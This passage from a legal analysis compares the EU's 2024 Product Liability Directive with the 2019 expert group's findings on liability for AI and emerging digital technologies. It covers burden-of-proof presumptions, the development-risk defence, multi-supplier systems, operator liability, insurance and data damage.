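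Two of the factors have no counterpart in the directive. The seriousness of the harm does not affect its presumptions, and a claimant cannot combine several possible causes for which one party is responsible. The group gave the example of a retailer's delivery robot that injures a pedestrian. The robot may have been defective from the start, the retailer may have failed to install an update, or an employee may have overloaded it. But a hacker, some teenagers or a falling roof tile could also have caused the accident.

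Suppose there is a 30% chance that the original defect caused the accident, a 20% chance that the missed update did, a 20% chance that the overloading did and a 30% chance that something else did. If a court attributes the first three causes to the retailer, their combined chance is 70%, and under the group's approach the retailer would have to prove that none of them caused the accident. A pedestrian who sued the robot's manufacturer under the directive could rely only on the 30% chance of an original defect, which is too low for Article 10(4). Any claim against the retailer for running the robot would depend on national law.

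### Changes to the 2022 proposal

The Commission's proposal contained the same presumptions, but its rule for complex cases was harder for claimants to satisfy. According to EU Monitor's *Legal provisions of COM(2022)495* (2022), the claimant had to show "on the basis of sufficiently relevant evidence" both that the product had contributed to the damage and that a defect or causal link was likely.

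The condition about contribution resembled finding 15, which applies only after proof that the technology caused harm. Lawmakers removed the condition. This could matter a great deal to a patient who blames a medicine for an illness, because the main dispute may be whether the medicine contributed at all. The patient can now rely on showing that the link is likely.

Lawmakers also dropped the phrase "sufficiently relevant evidence". The European Law Institute had objected that in most countries it would require more than a 51% probability, which would defeat the purpose of asking only for likelihood. Lawmakers changed difficulties "due to" technical or scientific complexity to difficulties "in particular due to" it, so other obstacles may count. Finding 15 expressly includes disproportionate costs. Article 10(4) does not mention them, but the new wording makes it easier to argue that they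 are relevant.

Some changes favoured defendants. The presumption now applies only where the difficulties remain "despite the disclosure of evidence", which makes it more of a last resort. Defendants also gained a right to evidence held by the claimant if they can show they need it to counter the claim (Article 9(2)). Business groups had asked for such a right in a joint letter of 20 October 2023, published as EuroCommerce's *Product Liability Directive* (2023). They also complained that Parliament wanted the mere "possibility" of a defect to be enough in complex cases. The final text kept the requirement that a defect be "likely".

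### The dispute over the presumptions

In November 2023, the law firm Jones Day's *Reversal of Burden of Proof* described the burden of proof as the most disputed part of the reform. In the EuroCommerce letter, business groups argued that vague terms such as "excessive difficulties" would reverse the burden in practice, and that companies would settle weak claims to avoid the cost of fighting them. The Institute for Legal Reform, an American business lobby, added that small firms and start-ups may lack the means to prove that they were not responsible.

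BusinessEurope, an employers' federation, questioned whether presumptions were needed. It cited a study which found that problems of evidence arose mainly with medicines and medical products, and that 60–70% of cases were settled. But a claimant who could not prove the case in court has little bargaining power and may settle for less, so the settlement figure is weaker evidence against the need for presumptions than it seems.

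The Commission considered reversing the burden of proof but rejected the idea. EU Monitor's *Explanatory Memorandum to COM(2022)495* (2022) describes an option that would have required the producer of any product to prove that it was not defective and did not cause the damage. This option went well beyond finding 15, which is limited to emerging digital technologies and to cases where proof is disproportionately hard. The Commission feared that a reversal would greatly increase manufacturers' liability risks, hamper innovation and possibly raise prices.

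It expected its chosen option to raise total compensation by €0.2 million to €43.5 million a year. This estimate gives little indication of the presumptions' effect, because the range is so wide and the option also included other changes, such as abolishing the €500 threshold for property damage.

Scholarship published since the directive's adoption partly supports industry's view of the presumptions' practical effect. Rimkutė explains that a defendant who withholds evidence loses if the judge is still in doubt at the end of the case. In her view, the presumptions, the absence of a fault requirement and the short list of defences all make product liability stricter. The law firm McDermott's *Key changes in the revised German Product Liability Act* reaches a similar conclusion about Germany's draft law, which does not formally reverse the burden of proof but could often leave defendants having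 to rebut a presumption. Still, the claimant must prove something before each presumption applies, whereas under the option that the Commission rejected, proof that the product caused damage would have been enough.

That option was close to what consumer groups wanted. BEUC (2020), the European consumer organisation, argued that an injured person should have to prove only damage resulting from a product. Its German counterpart, vzbv, criticised the 2022 proposal in *Product liability Brussels must make improvements* because consumers have hardly any chance of proving a defect in a connected device that is a "black box" to them. In Parliament, the Social Democrats and Greens also favoured reversing the burden of proof, according to Table.Media's *Product liability* (2023).

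The final text addresses part of this criticism by providing for disclosure, lowering the standard of proof and removing the condition about contribution. It does not help a claimant who has seen all the evidence and still cannot show that a defect is likely, perhaps because nobody understands why the system behaved as it did. This claimant could have won under finding 15 in a country where the standard of proof is near certainty.

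Who can use the presumption will depend largely on how national courts interpret "excessive difficulties", which recital 48 leaves them to assess case by case. The European Law Institute asked whether proof must be excessively difficult for the particular claimant or for anyone in that position. If the claimant's own means count, a person who cannot afford a software expert could qualify for the presumption while a wealthier victim of the same product could not.

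## Which proposals did lawmakers reject, narrow or go beyond?

The 2024 directive leaves out many of the 34 findings, but lawmakers did not necessarily reject them. Several concern negligence, insurance or the people who use a technology, which a law on defective products does not normally cover. Lawmakers most clearly rejected the proposal on the development-risk defence, which applies to defects that nobody could have discovered.

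### The development-risk defence

Finding 14 would have removed this defence for emerging digital technologies, but the Expert Group on Liability and New Technologies gave a narrower reason in its commentary. Products that learn, connect to other devices and face new cyberattacks will sometimes behave in ways their makers never designed. The group argued that a producer who could predict that something unforeseen might happen should not have the defence, even if the producer could not predict what. On that reasoning, the maker of a robot that keeps learning would lose the defence, but the maker of a fixed program with an undiscoverable flaw might keep it.

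The dispute over the development risks defence is older than the 1985 directive. Izquierdo Grau, in *The Development Risks Defence in the Digital Age* (2024), traces it to thalidomide, which a German company began selling in 1957 without clinical trials and which caused malformations in 4,000 babies. A 1976 draft of the directive made manufacturers liable even for defects that nobody could have discovered, and in 1979 the European Parliament proposed exempting them from liability for such defects. The final text was a compromise. Article 7(e) included the defence, and Article 15(1)(b) allowed each member state to remove it.

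The Commission's 2022 proposal kept the development risk defence but dropped member states' option to exclude it. The proposal gave the defence only to manufacturers (European Parliament, 2023), while Article 11(1)(e) of the final directive extends it to importers, distributors and other economic operators. Lawmakers also restored the option for member states during the negotiations, in Article 18.

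A member state that already excludes the defence may keep doing so if it notifies the Commission by 9 December 2026. Under the 1985 directive, Finland and Luxembourg excluded it for all products, Spain for medicines and food, and France for products derived from the human body. The deadline is still a few days away, so the list of exclusions is not yet final.

A member state may also introduce a new exclusion, but only if it covers specific categories of products, is justified by the public interest and is proportionate to its aim. The state must then wait up to six months while the Commission considers whether to issue a non-binding opinion. A government could apply finding 14 to self-driving cars this way, for example. Applying it to all emerging digital technologies would be harder, because they hardly form a specific category.

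The main argument for the defence is that a manufacturer cannot prevent an accident whose cause nobody could have discovered, so making it pay will not make it more careful. Insurers may also be unable to price such a risk, as the expert group acknowledged when it discussed compulsory insurance. An argument against the defence is that somebody has to bear the loss, and a manufacturer can spread it across all its buyers while an injured person cannot. Izquierdo Grau fears that manufacturers could use the defence to escape liability generally because AI is unpredictable, and argues that it should either not apply to AI products or apply very restrictively.

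Lawmakers narrowed the development risk defence by extending the period during which a defect must have been undiscoverable. Suppose a manufacturer sells a care robot in 2027 and can still update it. In 2029, researchers publish a new test that reveals a flaw in its vision software, which nobody could have found before. The manufacturer does nothing, and in 2030 the robot injures someone. Under the 1985 directive the defence would succeed, because only the knowledge available in 2027 matters. Under Article 11(1)(e) it should fail, because the flaw became discoverable while the robot was still within the manufacturer's control.

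The manufacturer might argue that it may choose the earlier date because the article mentions the time of sale "or" the period of control. Recital 52 refers only to the period of control, which favours the stricter reading. The recital also follows a 1997 judgment of the Court of Justice in setting the standard at the most advanced knowledge accessible to anyone, so the manufacturer's own ignorance is no excuse.

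If the robot had injured someone in 2028, before the new test existed, the manufacturer could still use the defence. Under finding 14, it would have had to pay in both cases. If the robot keeps learning, the claimant could also use the passage about unexpected behaviour in recital 32 to argue that the defect was the decision to let the robot learn without adequate limits, which the manufacturer knew about from the start. This comes close to the expert group's reasoning, but recital 32 is about what counts as a defect, and courts will have to decide whether it also limits the defence.

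### When nobody knows which part failed

Findings 29 and 30 cover systems whose parts come from several companies. If the victim can show that at least one part caused the damage in a way that triggers liability, but not which part, all the suppliers should be liable for the full amount. This would apply only to suppliers who cooperate in a "commercial and technological unit". To identify such a unit, courts would consider whether the companies market their parts together, how much the parts depend on each other and how specific the combination is.

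In the report's Illustration 20, a homeowner adds a smart alarm made by company A to a smart home system made by B. Installer C sets up the system, which runs on an ecosystem from D. Burglars break in, and the alarm system fails to alert the police. A, B and D have detailed contracts about how their parts work together and how to market them. If the owner can rule out C and any outside cause, finding 29 allows a claim against A, B and D together. Each is then liable for the whole loss unless they can show that their combined system was not to blame.

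Article 12(1) of the directive also provides for joint liability, but only between companies that are each already liable. Suppose one of the three products must have been defective, and the evidence suggests a 40% chance that it was the alarm, 30% that it was B's system and 30% that it was D's ecosystem. If the owner sues each company only for its own product, the presumption for difficult cases in Article 10(4) does not help them, because no single product is likely to have been the defective one.

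The owner's best chance is to rely on the manufacturer's control. Under Article 8(1), A is liable for a defective component if its connection to the alarm was within A's control, and Article 4(4) defines "component" broadly enough to include B's system and D's ecosystem. If the contracts show that A consented to these connections, A could be liable whichever part failed. The owner could also argue that a product meant to prevent damage is defective if it fails to do so (Article 7(2)(i)).

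This argument would fail if A had only made its alarm compatible with other companies' systems, because technical compatibility is not consent (recital 18). The expert group had worried that companies might artificially split a system into parts to obscure who was responsible, and its Finding 29 would have let courts look at how the companies actually cooperated. Under the directive, a company that avoids authorising connections to its product has a better chance of escaping liability for the other parts.

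Even a successful claim may not cover the whole loss. The burglars' involvement does not reduce A's liability (Article 13(1)), but Article 6 covers damage to or destruction of property, so the owner could claim for a smashed door but perhaps not for stolen jewellery.

Like the directive, the expert group generally left internet providers out of this shared responsibility. In Illustration 21, a network failure might have stopped the alarm from working, but the group would include the network provider in the unit only if the companies had marketed its service as part of the package.

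Lawmakers also considered small software firms, which the group's findings on shared liability do not mention. Parliament wanted to exempt these firms if another company was liable for the same damage. Under the final Article 12(2), a manufacturer that uses a small firm's software can instead agree with the firm not to seek repayment from it. The injured person can still sue either company.

### The factory robot

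In the report's Illustration 6, a robot that carries heavy parts around a factory leaves the building because its sensors malfunction, and runs into a passer-by. Under findings 9 and 10, the factory would be strictly liable as the operator, because it controls the risk of running the robot and benefits from its operation. For strict liability, the expert group mainly had in mind machines of a certain weight and speed that move around in public, such as vehicles, drones and delivery robots. It did not think such liability would usually suit smart home appliances or stationary robots in factories and operating theatres.

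Under the directive, the passer-by would sue the robot's manufacturer. The claim looks strong, because a factory robot that drives into the street has obviously malfunctioned, and the court would presume a defect under Article 10(2)(c). The factory would be liable only in unusual cases, for example if it had built the robot for its own use and so counted as its manufacturer (Article 4(10)(c)). If the sensors failed because the factory had neglected them, the manufacturer could argue that the defect arose after the sale, and the passer-by would need a claim against the factory under national law.

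In Finding 11, the group proposed that when a technology has more than one operator, strict liability should fall on the one with more control over the risk. The owner of an autonomous car, for example, decides when and where to use it, while a company may continuously supply its navigation, maps and software. The directive can make that company liable as a manufacturer or a provider of a related service, but only if a defect caused the accident.

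I would not count findings 9 to 11 as rejected. Product liability law makes companies pay for harm caused by defects. These findings would make operators pay for harm from risky activities, even if the technology was not defective. Article 2(4)(b) leaves national rules of this kind in place. The same goes for finding 12, a suggestion to reconsider defences in existing strict liability laws, such as the defence in some traffic laws that an accident was unavoidable.

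### Fault and the withdrawn AI Liability Directive

Finding 27 covers claims that depend on intent or negligence. Under this proposal, the defendant should have to disprove fault if the victim has proved that an emerging digital technology caused the harm but would face disproportionate difficulty and cost in proving fault. The proposal did not belong in the 2024 directive either, because claimants under that law never have to prove fault.

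The Commission took up the subject in a separate AI Liability Directive, proposed on the same day in September 2022 as the product liability reform. Courts could have ordered companies to disclose evidence about high-risk AI systems, and would have presumed a breach of the duty of care if a defendant disobeyed. If a claimant established fault, courts would also have presumed, under certain conditions, that the fault caused the AI system's output or its failure to produce one. The proposal was weaker than finding 27, because difficulty of proof alone would not have required the defendant to disprove fault. In its own draft, the European Law Institute had suggested an alternative to two separate directives.

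In its February 2025 work programme, the Commission announced that it would withdraw the proposed AI Liability Directive because it foresaw no agreement, and it did so later that year. It said it would assess whether to make a new proposal or choose another approach. The withdrawal left the burden of proving fault to national law, so neither that proposal nor the Product Liability Directive helped people injured by an AI system that was carelessly operated but not defective.

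Finding 17 would require producers to monitor their products after sale, and to design and describe them so that operators can use them safely. In one of the group's examples, an aircraft's new autopilot feature could, in very rare circumstances, cause a crash unless the pilot switches it off. The maker would have to warn the airline and possibly offer training.

The directive doesn't require manufacturers to monitor their products, but it gives them good reason to. A manufacturer that can still send updates may be liable for failing to provide one, and it can lose the development-risk defence once a flaw becomes discoverable, even if it wasn't looking for flaws. Poor instructions can also contribute to a finding that a product is defective (Article 7(2)(a)). A separate duty to monitor would matter more to a company whose factory burns down than to an injured individual, because only natural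 persons can claim for their own losses under the directive.

### Insurance and compensation funds

The expert group was cautious about compulsory insurance. In Finding 33, it described such insurance as more suitable when harm is more frequent or severe and the operator is less likely to be able to pay. The group warned that insurers might refuse to cover a new and poorly understood risk, in which case an insurance requirement could keep the technology off the market. It mentioned a cap on liability as one partial remedy.

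The directive does not require insurance, although the Commission must report on the availability of product liability insurance by 9 December 2030 (Article 20). Finding 33 is mainly about operators, so the lack of an insurance requirement is weak evidence that lawmakers rejected it. But Article 15 rules out the group's partial remedy in product liability claims, because it forbids national law from limiting a company's liability to the injured person.

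In Finding 34, the expert group suggested compensation funds for victims who are entitled to compensation but cannot collect it. The group saw no general need for new funds if the liability rules worked properly, but it recommended them alongside compulsory insurance to cover harm from uninsured or unidentified technology. It also suggested that people seriously injured through cybercrime could receive compensation in the same way as victims of violent crime.

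Article 8(5) allows member states to use or create compensation schemes when the liable companies are insolvent or have ceased to exist, and also when nobody is liable under the directive. The second situation goes beyond finding 34, which covers only people with a valid claim. The article changes little in practice, because it is optional for member states and, under recital 11, the directive already does not affect compensation schemes outside liability law. A version from the negotiations would have prohibited public funding, but under the final article schemes should "preferably" not use public money, and recital 41 leaves the choice to member states.

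### Where lawmakers went further

Finding 32 recommends liability for damaged data in four situations:

- a contract provides for it;
- the damage interferes with a property right in the storage medium, or with another interest that the law protects as property;
- the person who caused the damage broke a criminal law or another binding rule meant to prevent it;
- the person intended to cause harm.

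The group did not want to treat data exactly like physical property. People constantly access and change data that others control, and the group feared that a general ban on doing so would create excessive liability.

Its Illustration 26 shows how much this leaves out. Someone carelessly damages a cloud company's servers and deletes a customer's files. The customer does not own the servers and has no contract with the person who damaged them. The customer may therefore have no claim against that person, unless the person broke a relevant rule or the law protects another of the customer's interests.

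Under Article 6(1)(c) of the directive, a person can claim for destroyed or corrupted data without fitting into any of these four categories. If a defective backup program deletes the customer's family photographs, it does not matter who owns the servers or whether the manufacturer broke a rule. But the directive is narrower in that it applies only to damage from defective products, and the careless person in Illustration 26 did not supply one.

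It also excludes data that people use for professional purposes, even if they use it privately too. The aim, according to recital 22, is to avoid an excessive number of lawsuits. The directive excludes physical property only if it is used exclusively for professional purposes. If a defective heater starts a fire that destroys a laptop a freelance photographer uses for both work and private purposes, she can claim for the laptop and for the cost of recovering her holiday pictures, but not her clients' pictures.

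Lawmakers also extended liability to fulfilment service providers, which the 34 findings do not mention. These companies handle at least two of warehousing, packaging, addressing and dispatching. An injured person can sue one if the manufacturer is outside the EU and has no importer or authorised representative in the EU (Article 8(1)(c)).

### An early critique of the report

In *The Expert Group's Report on Liability for Artificial Intelligence*, Bertolini and Episcopo (2021) agreed with much of the group's analysis of existing law but criticised its solutions. They objected that "AI and other emerging technologies" is too varied a category for one set of liability rules, because a surgical robot, a trading program and a vacuum cleaner carry different risks. They argued that lawmakers should regulate each class of application separately, as they already do with drones.

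The directive's rules apply to all products, so courts do not have to decide whether something is an emerging technology. This may also help explain why lawmakers did not remove the development-risk defence for digital technology alone. But the directive is even less tailored to particular technologies than the 2019 report, so it lacks the separate regimes that Bertolini and Episcopo wanted.

They also criticised the group's use of significant harm and public places to decide when operators should be strictly liable. They argued that without a list of high-risk technologies, an operator might learn which standard applied only after an accident. The public-places test could also exclude a smart home device that burns down a private house and kills guests who never agreed to the risk. The directive avoids this second problem for defective products, because a manufacturer's liability does not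 depend on where the accident happens or how severe the injury is.

Bertolini and Episcopo's critique of the evidence rules still largely applies. They considered "disproportionate difficulties" too vague and expected countries to interpret it differently. The directive's "excessive difficulties" has the same weakness. They also pointed out that access to a log is of little use to someone who cannot afford an expert to interpret it. A court can now order a company to present evidence in an understandable form, but the claimant may still need the expert. Bertolini and Episcopo preferred to presume both the defect and the causal link and let the company disprove them, whereas the directive requires the claimant to establish something first.

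The directive deals better with their objections to finding 24, on breaches of safety rules. They worried that "safety rules" might include voluntary technical standards, although the group had tried to exclude standards that merely develop in practice. Article 10(2)(b) refers to mandatory requirements in EU or national law. They also thought that breaking a safety rule should automatically lead to liability. Article 7(1) partly meets this objection, since a breach can establish the defect, but the claimant must still prove the breach and causation.

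Bertolini and Episcopo's most practical complaint was that strict liability for operators would add possible defendants without making clear whom to sue first. After a crash involving an autonomous car, the victim might have claims against its producer, its owner and the company running its software, and might sue the owner because that was easiest. They wanted a single starting point for claims. The directive comes close to this for defects, because the manufacturer of the finished car is also liable for defective components within its control. It does not help the victim decide whether to sue the manufacturer under the directive or the owner under national traffic law.

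One proposal was to make the machine itself the single defendant for some technologies, by giving it a legal personality like a company's, with its own capital and insurance. The expert group had rejected this idea in finding 8. It argued that if an autonomous car had too little money to compensate its victims, they would pursue the person who benefited from it, and that if the car had enough, its legal personality would be a formality. Lawmakers did not adopt the idea either, and under Article 4(10) only a natural or legal person can be a manufacturer.
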